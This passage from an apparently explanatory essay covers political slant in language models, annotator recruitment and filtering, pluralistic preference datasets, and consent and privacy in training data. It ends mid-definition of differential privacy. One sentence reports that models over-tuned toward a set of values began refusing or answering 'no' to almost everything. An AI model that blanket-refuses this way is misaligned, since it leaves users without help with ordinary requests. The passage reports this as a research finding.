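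Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each text on a five-step scale from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) through 0 (balanced or unclear) to −2 (only arguments against). A model's position on a proposal is its average over the neutrally worded tasks, leaving out refusals. On introducing a third legal gender, for example, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts scored +2, one scored +1, 25 scored 0, 17 scored −1 and 20 scored −2. This gives

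(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

or mild opposition. The parties' positions came from the questionnaires, on the same scale but without a zero. The researchers took the gap between model and party on each of the 97 proposals and averaged the gaps.

The Social Democrats, a centre-left party, were nearest to all six models, at distances between 1.45 and 1.52. But after correction for multiple comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Grok was in the middle by this measure, equally close to the Social Democrats and to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. It stood out on particular issues, scoring +1.22 on obliging health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other models averaged −0.03.

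### Why the verdicts differ

The country is part of the explanation. GPT-5.5 supported single-payer healthcare and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which both count as left-wing positions in the United States. Sweden has had tax-funded healthcare for everyone and no death penalty for decades, so the same answers would hardly distinguish one Swedish party from another. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), whose method the Swedish team adapted, found that eight models from 2024 were all much closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 20 American issues. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Swedish politics is further to the left. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different models and issues, and *IssueBench* compared models with voters while the Swedish study compared them with parties.

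The tasks differed as well. Röttger and colleagues criticise multiple-choice tests because few people use chatbots that way, and a model's choice among fixed options often disagrees with what it writes when free to answer at length. The Washington Post asked for answers to political questions, while the Swedish team asked for essays, press releases and social media posts. OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the Post's test and the most balanced in the Swedish one, where most of its texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals. The two teams used different OpenAI models, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 were in both tests, so a change of version can't explain all the differences between the results.

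The Swedish scoring method probably makes models look more moderate than they are. A model that never took a side would score 0 on everything. Every party's position is one or two steps from 0, so this model would be between 1 and 2 steps from each party. All the distances in the study fall in that range.

The models also tended to argue in favour of whatever was proposed. Excluding Grok, they averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the first would extend legal recognition and the second would undo a reform of it. The wording may be partly responsible, as one supposedly neutral prompt asked for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. Because some proposals come from the left and others from the right, a model that agrees with all of them will appear centrist on average. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that agreement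 with a proposal is not an ideology, and they had not yet finished checking the classifications against human coders.

The Washington Post's method instead counts an answer as balanced if it contains arguments from both sides, however common or well supported those arguments are. Gemini was the only model to offer a case for using the American military to conquer new territory, which counts as a success by this method. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a one-sided answer may sometimes be better.

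Americans' judgements support the newspaper's finding, at least for American politics. In 2025, researchers showed 10,007 people anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and asked them to compare the slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Respondents rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, and the newspaper's test a year later also found Google's less slanted than OpenAI's. Three quite different methods have now given the same result, so it is fairly safe to conclude that most models' default answers lean left by American standards. The evidence that they are moderate by Swedish standards is weaker.

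### What the distances leave out

None of these measures shows whom a developer consulted. A model can match wheelchair users' survey answers because the developer recruited wheelchair users as annotators, because the published survey results were in its training data, or because wheelchair users' opinions happen to resemble everyone else's. The distance between the model's answers and theirs is the same in all three cases. It is evidence of how accurately the model has captured a view, but not of whether anyone authorised the use of that view or could contest it.

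Even as a measure of accuracy, comparing a model's answers with survey responses is limited by the questionnaire. Respondents can choose only from the listed answers, and a multiple-choice question rarely records why they chose. Suppose 80 per cent of wheelchair users want more car-free streets because parked cars block the dropped kerbs. A model could reproduce the 80 per cent but wrongly attribute it to a concern for clean air. Wu and Bodhwani point out that matching how often people give an answer doesn't show that a model has identified their reasons, and that showing this requires separate evidence.

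Neither of the two political tests asked people whether they recognised a model's account of their view. The teams behind the Swedish questionnaires determined the parties' positions from expert opinion, manifestos and the parties' own replies, and a language model judged what the models wrote. Grok's essays on deportation, for example, scored close to the Sweden Democrats' position, but nobody asked the party's voters whether the essays made the case as they would have.

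## Who is asked to judge: recruiting annotators and choosing what they compare

Researchers often say little about the people whose judgements make up their data. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers frequently reported how they found annotators and how much those annotators labelled, but often left out pay, language proficiency and social background. Reporting improved over the period.

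These details matter because every later step depends on the judgements collected at the start. If no wheelchair users take part, no method of combining the annotators' judgements can supply what they would have said.

### Getting into the pool

Community Alignment, a preference dataset from Meta, is an unusually well-documented attempt to recruit a wide range of annotators. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) report collecting 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They hired annotators through a vendor and gave it target shares for age, gender, education and ethnicity. The targets mostly reflected each country's users of generative AI rather than its whole population, so they gave less weight to people who avoid such tools.

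The vendor missed the targets anyway. It could usually invite the right mix of people, but some groups took up the work more than others, and 69 per cent of the Indian annotators were men. People over 55 struggled with the annotation software and needed help by video call. All the instructions were in English, and annotators had to explain their choices in English so that the vendor's managers could check them. This ruled out people who speak no English, even though two thirds of the comparisons were in other languages.

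Education was the hardest characteristic to balance. About 82 per cent of the Indian annotators had finished a post-secondary course. Zhang and colleagues recruited a second wave of annotators from under-represented groups, then selected 2,215 people who roughly matched their countries' populations on age, gender and ethnicity. They gave up on matching education, so the balanced subset also lacks people such as farm workers who speak only Hindi.

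### The arithmetic of small groups

Random selection would avoid these distortions, but it would still leave small groups with few judgements. Suppose wheelchair users are 2 per cent of a population and a developer shows each item to five people at random. The chance that at least one of the five uses a wheelchair is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

or about one item in ten. They would form a majority of the five on about one item in 13,000. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wheelchair user, the developer would need 149 annotators per item. Community Alignment has ten or more annotators for 2,582 of its prompts, which is a lot by the standards of the field, and ten random people would include a wheelchair user 18 per cent of the time.

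A proportional sample of 1,500 people would contain about 30 wheelchair users. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points for the whole sample and 18 for the wheelchair users. Reducing their margin to five points would take about 385 wheelchair users, and a proportional sample would need more than 19,000 people to include that many.

In practice, recruitment can make a small group even less likely to be represented among an item's annotators. If wheelchair users join the platform at half the rate of other people, a group of five annotators will include one of them on only 5 per cent of items. People who can't operate the annotation software will never be included, however many people the developer hires.

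### Whose judgement should count

A proportional sample gives everyone's judgement the same weight. This is the right design for finding out what a population thinks, but it means a wheelchair user's opinion about dropped kerbs counts no more than anyone else's.

Pollsters oversample a small group, interviewing extra members of it, when they think its views matter enough to measure properly. This tells a developer more about the group but doesn't necessarily give the group more influence. Suppose wheelchair users are 2 per cent of a population, and a developer recruits 300 of them and 1,200 other people, where a proportional sample would have 30 and 1,470. The margin of error for wheelchair users falls from 18 points to about six, but the developer still has to decide how much their answers should count. To estimate the opinion of the whole population, the developer gives each wheelchair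 user's answer a weight of 0.1 and everyone else's a weight of 1.225, which returns the group to 2 per cent of the total. If the developer pools the answers without weights, the group makes up 20 per cent.

A developer can also recruit only the people most affected by a question, on the assumption that experience makes their judgement better informed or more legitimate. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) notes that hate-speech researchers still use annotators who may not know the subject and may be influenced by stereotypes. Deciding who is affected is difficult. Dropped kerbs clearly affect wheelchair users, but car-free streets affect several groups, including shopkeepers, delivery drivers and people who live on the roads that take the diverted traffic. Recruiting by group also depends on people disclosing their membership, and 18 per cent of the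 American annotators in Community Alignment preferred not to state their ethnicity.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, using Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants. In the United States and Britain, they matched their samples to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they set quotas so that each region had a similar number of people, because Europeans and North Americans would otherwise have dominated. Each person held about six conversations with language models on topics of their own choice and rated the responses on a sliding scale. The sample still leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

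Kirk and colleagues then used the ratings to simulate panels that chose a model for everybody. They repeatedly drew a panel from the American sample, let it pick its favourite of 21 models, and calculated how well the choice suited other Americans. Panels of ten people made poor choices more often than panels of 100, and all-male panels made worse choices for the population than mixed ones. All-white panels of 100 produced higher average satisfaction across the population than representative panels of the same size, but left non-white Americans worse off.

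No panel could have satisfied everyone. The most popular model had only a 45 per cent chance of being an American's first choice in a set of up to four. The models date from 2023, so the rankings matter little now, but the conflict between average and minority preferences doesn't depend on which models people were rating.

### Filters that remove dissent

Annotators can earn more by clicking through tasks without reading them, so developers need a way to catch those who do. Zhang and colleagues used attention tests in which only one response was relevant to the request, which someone with unusual opinions can pass as easily as anyone else. They also checked annotators' written explanations, and removed more than 350 people who failed several checks.

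Many other filters score annotators by how often they agree with each other, which is riskier. Suppose 100 annotators label posts as harmful or harmless. Eighty-nine share one standard and call 20 per cent of the posts harmful. Ten others flag the same posts and half of the rest, perhaps because the posts are about people like them. The last annotator is a spammer who always clicks "harmless". Each member of the large group agrees with the other annotators on 96 per cent of labels on average, compared with 76 per cent for the spammer and 63 per cent for each of the ten dissenters. A developer who removes the ten lowest scorers would therefore remove all the dissenters but keep the spammer.

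Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, would do better. This spammer would score zero, so the developer would remove him first. But the ten dissenters would be next, and whether they stay depends on how many people the developer decides to remove.

Real annotators pose much the same problem. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters, including kappa, on two datasets with known spammers. One contained safety ratings of harmful language, and 19 of its 123 annotators were spammers. The other was a survey of crowdworkers about their work, and 40 of its 207 respondents were spammers. On the safety ratings, kappa and one other filter identified spammers most accurately when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 per cent of annotators. On the survey, no filter did better than keeping everyone.

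The filters failed partly because they are based on a wrong idea of spam. Most spammers' answers looked just like other people's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat a single answer, while genuine annotators varied theirs. Fleisig and colleagues found it best to remove fewer than 5 per cent of annotators, because heavier filtering moved the average label away from the genuine annotators' average. That leaves most of the spam in, since spammers made up 15 per cent of one group of annotators and 19 per cent of the other. The threshold may not hold for other datasets, because only two of the 22 they considered had the necessary records.

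*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method for separating systematic disagreement from noise. In simulations, the method recovered the labels of both a majority group and a minority group that had supplied a quarter as much data. It is less reliable when too few minority annotators have labelled an item, so filtering can't fully make up for recruiting too few of them.

Researchers seldom choose annotators for balance. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 103 datasets about what makes an argument good, a question on which people reasonably differ. Only five datasets had annotators balanced on social background or a similar property. For 18 datasets, the creators selected annotators for consistency with experts, and for three they excluded people who were inconsistent with other annotators.

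### Instructions and working conditions

An annotator who passes the filters may still not report what she thinks. Zhang and colleagues told annotators to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. But annotators also had to justify 28 per cent of their choices in writing, and those who repeatedly wrote poor justifications lost the work. The auditors were supposed to judge effort, not opinion, but an annotator can't be sure of that and may find it safer to pick the response whose merits are easiest to explain in English.

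*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of companies that label images, documents more direct pressure. Clients' wishes reached the labellers through a chain of communication, and when people disagreed about how to interpret an image, a team meeting could settle on the client's view. Workers who need the contract have good reason to learn that view in advance. If they do, their labels will agree closely, and someone who sees only the labels may mistake this for a consensus.

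Annotators' pay varies widely. Participants in PRISM earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Community Alignment's vendor paid between $28 and $90 an hour for the same kind of judgement, depending on the annotator's country and education. Pay affects whose judgements a developer gets, because low rates keep out people who can find better work. Irregular work also keeps out people who need a steady income.

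Ziems and colleagues point out that people who test models for harmful behaviour may spend long periods reading toxic or disturbing material, which can harm their mental health. They conclude that the people behind the data are undervalued and underprotected. Such material can also affect whose views are represented, because if the people a text insults are more likely to quit, the remaining annotators will be more tolerant of it than the public is. Kirk and colleagues call participation in their own project "thin", because the people who make RLHF work do not usually share in the profits.

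### Preferences that no response offers

An annotator can only choose among the responses she is shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate responses are secular, a religious annotator has to pick a secular one, and the dataset records it as her preference. A reward model trained on that dataset learns which secular replies are better but gets no direct evidence about religious ones.

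To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday requests. The researchers had prepared three of the responses, two reflecting opposite ends of a scale of values and one balanced between them. The two main scales came from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression.

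People's choices varied widely within every country, but the models' responses did not. In English, all 21 models tested gave answers on the secular, self-expressive side, in a range that covered only 41 per cent of people's scores. When a model independently produced four responses to the same request, the usual way to collect preference data, at least one was traditional only 15 per cent of the time and at least one was survival-oriented 30 per cent of the time.

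Drawing more responses in the same way is inefficient. If each response has a 4 per cent chance of being traditional, four independent draws will include one about 15 per cent of the time, because 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15. Reaching 60 per cent would take 23 draws, which is too many for an annotator to compare. Zhang and colleagues use negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this by asking a single model to write all four responses at once, with the instruction that they should "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60 per cent and the share with a survival-oriented response to 53 per cent.

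They also tested whether the change affects what a model can learn. GPT-4o played an annotator with a fixed preference, such as always choosing the more traditional response, and the researchers tuned Llama 3.3 70B on its choices. They then counted how often GPT-4o judged the tuned model's answers more traditional than the original model's, where 50 per cent would mean no change. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, the figure was 50 per cent with independent responses from one model, 53 with PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models, and 82 with negatively correlated responses. GPT-4o both chose the responses and scored the results, so the experiment is good evidence of what a model can learn from a dataset, but not of whether religious people would recognise their values in the tuned model.

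The method also depends on what the model treats as diverse. If a view common among wheelchair users is missing from the model's training data, asking for diverse values won't produce it. Somebody also has to choose the questions. When Zhang and colleagues had a model generate requests for annotators to discuss, they told it to avoid politics, physical and mental health, and civil rights, among other subjects. Annotators could raise these subjects in the requests they wrote themselves, but a question about disability rights would come up only if one of them thought to ask it.

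### Survey answers in place of comparisons

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) use the Integrated Values Survey instead of recruiting annotators. For that survey, trained interviewers questioned nationally representative samples in 92 countries, mostly face to face. The researchers chose 20 of these countries and took 100 respondents from each, matching the national population on sex, age and education. Language models then read each person's background and answers, invented situations in which the person's values would matter, and wrote one response the person should prefer and one they should not. This produced about 500,000 synthetic comparisons.

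The 2,000 people agreed to answer an interviewer's questions, and a language model inferred from their answers what they would want from a chatbot. None of them compared any AI responses. The advantage is that the survey includes people who would never sign up to an annotation platform or speak to a vendor in English. Agarwal and colleagues could not find enough people on Prolific in Malaysia or Zimbabwe even to evaluate their results there. But small groups are still a problem. A group that makes up 2 per cent of a country would have about two members in a random sample of 100, and 13 per cent of such samples would include none.

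When the researchers tuned a small Llama model on one country's data, its average error against that country's profile in a separate study of national cultures fell by between 16 and 28 per cent. In a blind test, evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan chose the tuned model's response as more typical of their country's values 66 per cent of the time, though Brazil's result, taken separately, was not statistically significant. Because the evaluators judged what was typical rather than what they preferred, the test measures descriptive representation and shows little about how well the model represents people whose values are unusual for their country. The tuned models also differed from one another much less than the countries do, keeping only about 18 per cent of the variation between countries.

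All of these projects drew on far more people than the preference datasets of a few years earlier. Anthropic released a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) in 2022, the year OpenAI published InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to Zhang and colleagues, 115 people made the 169,352 comparisons in HH, and 28 of them made most, so those 28 must have averaged at least 3,000 each. The last column below shows how many people each dataset would include from a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population if recruitment were perfectly proportional.

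| Dataset | People | What they did | Comparisons | Members of a 2% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 115 | Compared responses | 169,352 | 2 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Rated responses in their own conversations | 27,172 | 30 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Chose among four responses | 233,319 | 72 |
| PLURAL | 2,000 | Answered a survey | about 500,000, all synthetic | 40 |

The number of comparisons in a dataset is a poor guide to how many people's views it contains and how evenly they contributed. In Community Alignment, the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, so a reward model that counts every comparison equally gives the busiest annotator nearly ten times the weight of the median one.

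### Tuning models on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models differ depending on whose judgements they are trained on. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 different responses. All the responses came from an old open model without safety training, which the researchers chose so that raters would see plenty of objectionable text.

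Raters of the same response disagreed about 85 per cent of the time. Men rated responses as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and 21 per cent less stereotypically biased. Conservatives' ratings for sensitivity and emotional awareness were 27 to 28 per cent higher than liberals'. Black participants' ratings were 44 per cent higher than white participants' for emotional awareness and 58 per cent higher for sensitivity. Raters in their fifties rated responses as 41 per cent less helpful than the youngest adults did. These group differences come from a regression that holds the other characteristics constant, and they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating, not the size of the gap on the five-point scale.

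People within each group also disagreed about toxicity. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, every group scored between 0.33 and 0.44, so one woman's rating would not reliably predict another's.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to tune seven language models on the ratings of one group at a time, with equal amounts of data from each group, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models tuned on men's. For emotional awareness, models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those tuned on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant, so whom a developer asks for ratings does affect how the model behaves, though only slightly.

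The way the researchers recorded and combined the ratings had larger effects. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untuned models, and training on the same ratings cut down to two categories reduced it by 0.198. The finer scale was thus about 22 per cent more effective, though the two-category version also threw away every neutral rating. The treatment of disagreement mattered more:

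| What the model learned from | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater chosen for each response | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than taking a majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that inclusive methods improve safety. The second half of the table supports this less than it seems to, because raters agreed fully on only about 250 responses, and a model trained on so few would probably change little whatever the ratings were. The result for averaging is more informative, because averaging did about as well as keeping every rating even though it hides individual dissent. The benefit may have come from knowing that opinion on a response was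 mixed, which a majority vote conceals, rather than from having each person's view on record.

### What a lower toxicity score measures

GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with those of human experts 85 per cent of the time, so the drop in toxicity is probably real by the experts' standard. But the raters didn't share a single standard. Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the original responses than white participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. We can't tell from the scores whether these models became less emotionally aware, or whether they learned what Black participants regard as emotional awareness and lost marks because GPT-4o-mini scores it by a different standard.

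A model can also become less toxic without taking on anyone's views. When Zhang and colleagues pushed some of their models too hard towards a set of values, the models started refusing to answer or saying "no" to almost everything. Such a model would have an excellent toxicity score but be useless to all the groups whose ratings went into it.

So the 53 per cent figure is evidence that a majority vote discards information a developer could use to make a model less offensive, which is a practical reason to keep dissenting ratings. It does not show that the dissenters were better represented. To establish that, Ali and colleagues would have had to ask the people who had been in the minority to compare the tuned models without knowing which was which.

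## Consent and privacy: who can be in the data and who can stay out

Paid annotators know they are supplying judgements, but most other people whose words reach a model supply them by using a website or a chatbot. Whether those people count as having agreed depends largely on a setting that somebody else chose. Consent also affects whose views a model represents, because people who refuse may think differently from people who don't.

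### Training on users' conversations

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 documents in which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI describe what they do with conversations. They concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. In an opt-out system like this, a company uses the data unless the user objects, whereas an opt-in system requires the user's agreement first.

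The evidence is better for some companies than for others. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the finding about Amazon rests on a notice in its Nova chatbot that the company may keep conversations to improve its AI models. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI offered a way to opt out, but Meta offered no clear one. King and colleagues contradict themselves on Google, listing an opt-out in their summary table but describing the way to opt out as unclear in their text.

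Most of these policies date from May 2025, and companies revise them often. Anthropic used to train only on chats from users who had opted in, but switched to an opt-out system in September 2025. Its 2026 summary of training data still describes this as training with the user's permission, which may now mean only that the user did not change a setting. OpenAI still trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026.

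OpenAI does not train on data from its business products unless the customer opts in. King and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which organisations automatically receive the privacy that consumers have to ask for. This affects whose conversations a company learns from. For example, a self-employed lawyer with a personal account contributes her conversations until she opts out, while a lawyer whose firm has a business contract contributes nothing at work unless the firm opts in.

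Most people never change a default, so leaving it alone is weak evidence of agreement. King and colleagues also object to how companies present the choice. OpenAI labels its setting "Improve the model for everyone", which they think is meant to make people feel guilty about switching it off. Microsoft argues that more diverse conversations help its Copilot assistant serve different languages and cultures. The argument has some merit, since people who leave the data can't shape the model through it. But Microsoft uses it to justify a default and gives users no say in how it uses the diversity they contribute, which is close to the misuse of inclusion that Hoffmann describes.

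Conversations can also reveal more than a form would. A question about a step-free route to a clinic may disclose both a disability and an illness. Only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and sensitive details from chats before training, though the others may do so without mentioning it. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* asks people not to enter sensitive information that they would not want the company to review or use. A wheelchair user who followed this advice would have to leave out her disability, which is what makes her view of the city's pavements different.

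### Websites that opt out by default

On websites, the same inertia can keep people's words out of the data. EU copyright law lets developers copy lawfully accessible text for data mining unless the rightholder has reserved that use in a machine-readable form. Rightholders usually do this with a line in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million working sites from Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany that October. Depending on the country, between 0.7 and 3.8 per cent of them opted out of AI training.

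Lawenda then worked out who had set each opt-out. Default settings of platforms and hosting companies accounted for 78 per cent of the opt-outs on the Czech list and 71 per cent on the Slovak one. Nearly all of these came from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. Its standard settings allow search engines but forbid AI training unless the shop's owner changes them. This opt-out seems to have appeared on its shops within a few weeks in August and September 2026. Without Shoptet, the Czech opt-out rate would have been 0.84 per cent instead of 3.82. Across the companies in the study, opt-outs that are on by default covered 60 to 95 per cent of a company's sites, while those that owners have to switch on covered at most 2.1 per cent.

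Lawenda points out that the figure of roughly three quarters is too high for the Slovak web as a whole. The lists came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose crawler obeys robots.txt, so most sites that block this crawler never get onto them. In a random sample of 10,000 registered Slovak domains, 4.3 per cent of the working sites opted out, compared with 2.9 per cent on the list. Defaults accounted for only 30 per cent of the opt-outs in the sample. Owners probably make more of these decisions than it appears from the lists, although software also wrote many of the files that look individual.

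Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets for its customers "delegated consent". It may well protect shop owners who would have refused if they had thought about it. But it is weak evidence of what any particular owner wants, and the owner of a site often didn't write what is on it. A forum may opt out even though a wheelchair user who posts there about kerbs would be glad to contribute, or stay open even though she would object. One alternative Lawenda considers is to ask owners directly when they set up a site, which at least records a decision, but the forum's users still wouldn't be asked.

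Sites on a list of the most popular domains opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as other sites, depending on the country. Their owners may have more technical help, or content that is worth more to AI developers, but the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### When one group refuses more often

Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of an assistant's users. Forty per cent of its members leave their conversations in the training data, compared with 80 per cent of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, 40 members and 720 others remain, so the group's share falls from 10 per cent to 40/760, or about 5.3 per cent. More generally, if the group is a proportion p of all users, and the proportions who stay are r in the group and s outside it, then its share of the data is

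p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·s)

The developer can correct for this by weighting each remaining member's data by s/r, which here is 2. The 40 members then count as 80, which is again 10 per cent of 800.

Doubling the weight restores the group's share, but it restores the group's views only if the members who stayed think like those who left, and they may not. Suppose 60 of the 100 members believe an assistant should never guess whether a user is disabled, and people with this view are warier of sharing their chats. Fifteen of them stay, along with 25 of the other 40. The view then has the support of 60 per cent of the group but only 37.5 per cent of its members in the data, and doubling everyone's weight doesn't change that percentage. To do better, the developer would need to know something about the people who left, and those people declined to provide that information.

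Weighting has other limits. Counting 40 people twice doesn't make the estimate of their group's views any more precise. The developer also needs to know which users belong to the group and what proportion of them refused. If the group is defined by disability or religion, that means collecting sensitive information to correct a bias caused by people's wish for privacy.

King and colleagues want the law to require developers to ask users to opt in. This would give a company much less data, but not necessarily less representative data, because the group's share depends only on the ratio of r to s. If 2 per cent of the group and 4 per cent of everyone else opted in, the group would again have a share of 5.3 per cent, though the data would come from 38 people out of every 1,000 instead of 760. The reduction might hardly matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users, but it would be serious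 for a small group on a small service, since only two of the 38 would be members. Whether opt-in would improve or worsen the ratio is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from group to group.

### Annotators who want to withdraw

An annotator who agrees to do a task may not know what else she is agreeing to. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan et al., 2022) lists questions for dataset developers to answer publicly, such as what risks they explained to annotators beforehand and whether annotators can later remove their data. It also recommends that developers who ask about annotators' backgrounds disclose in advance how they will store and publish the answers.

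Disclosure is not much use to workers who can't afford to say no. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94 per cent of crowdworkers had done work that a client rejected or did not pay for. A worker with that experience may hesitate to skip a question about her religion, even if it is marked optional.

To show how their questions work, Díaz and colleagues invented a dataset of tweets that annotators rate for toxicity. The imaginary developers publish every rating with a broad description of the annotator, but keep no record linking names to ratings. This protects the annotators, but it also means they can't withdraw their ratings if they change their minds, because nobody can tell which ratings are theirs. The developers tell them this before they begin, and they can stop at any time.

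Developers need some link between an annotator and her judgements to let her withdraw or to model her as an individual, but someone could also use that link to expose her. One compromise is to label her judgements with a random code and have a separate organisation hold the list matching codes to names. She can then withdraw through that organisation, provided she trusts it. Alternatively, only the annotator could keep the code, and nobody would hold a list. She could no longer withdraw if she lost the code, and the platform that pays her would probably still have a record of her work.

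Even with a link, withdrawal does little once the developer has trained a model. King and colleagues note that a company can delete a conversation and still benefit from the models trained on it. Ziems and colleagues describe "unlearning" methods, which try to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered three companies to delete both personal data and the algorithms they had built with it, but it has not done this to any large developer of language models. An annotator who withdraws can realistically hope that the developer will leave her judgements out of the next version.

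### Why small groups are easier to identify

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) argues that developers should publish each annotator's judgements separately, preferably without names, and add the annotators' social backgrounds where they can do so responsibly. It reports that in a dataset about whether texts were positive or negative, Black annotators agreed with the majority label less often than white annotators did. Finding this difference required records that linked each annotator's judgements to their race.

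The same dataset also shows how annotators can be exposed. Its 1,481 annotators included four Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders, two people who identified as Middle Eastern and one non-binary person. Anyone who knew that a particular non-binary person had taken part could identify all of that person's ratings, and annotators rated 40 texts each on average. Prabhakaran and colleagues excluded groups with fewer than 50 annotators from their comparison because the numbers were too small to support a conclusion, so the people at greatest risk of exposure gained nothing from the analysis.

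Traits that seem harmless separately can identify someone in combination. Suppose a developer has 1,500 annotators, 30 of whom use wheelchairs, and publishes everyone's gender in two categories, age in five bands and region of the country in four. That makes 40 combinations. If people are spread over them at random, about half the wheelchair users will be the only wheelchair user in their combination, while each combination will contain about 37 annotators who don't use a wheelchair.

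The usual remedy is to merge categories until every combination contains several people, as the developers of the imaginary tweet dataset do. This is safer but hides differences. If "wheelchair user" becomes "disabled", nobody can distinguish a wheelchair user's judgements about kerbs from a deaf person's. Developers can instead keep the details and vet everyone who applies to see them. That excludes some people who might misuse the data, and perhaps also some who would have checked the developer's claims.

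Less invasive questions can avoid part of the problem. Díaz and colleagues point out that relevant experience does not always follow demographic lines. The developers in their hypothetical example look for annotators who have experienced online harassment, broadly defined, whatever group they belong to. Similarly, the developer of a transport assistant could ask people whether they need step-free routes. This requires no diagnosis, and a "yes" identifies nobody because parents with prams would give the same answer. For the same reason, the answers can't show whether wheelchair users and parents with prams want different things. Developers can also ask for less, and there is some evidence that giving fewer judgements does not measurably worsen prediction, as a later section discusses.

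A survey technique from 1965, randomised response, hides the truth of each answer instead. Every respondent answers truthfully with a fixed probability, say 75 per cent, and otherwise gives the opposite answer, so a "yes" proves nothing about the person who gave it. If 2 per cent of people use a wheelchair, then the share who say yes will be about

0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98 = 0.26

and the researcher can work backwards from 26 per cent to 2. The trouble is the precision. With 1,500 respondents, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 0.7 if everyone answers truthfully, so the estimate could not even establish that wheelchair users exist. And only about 6 per cent of the people who said yes would be wheelchair users, which makes it very hard to learn what wheelchair users think. The technique is much better suited to common traits than to rare ones.

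None of these methods deals with what the judgements reveal about the person who made them. Someone's ratings of posts about a religion may suggest that she belongs to it, and a written explanation may make it obvious. King and colleagues consider it debatable whether anyone can fully anonymise chats, even by deleting all the names.

### Differential privacy

Randomised response is the simplest example of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can reveal about one person. The ordinary version protects a single record. The user-level version protects everything that one user contributed, which matters for preference data because annotators often make dozens of comparisons. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, define it as follows. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ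 in the data of only one user. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private at the user level if, for every set O of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

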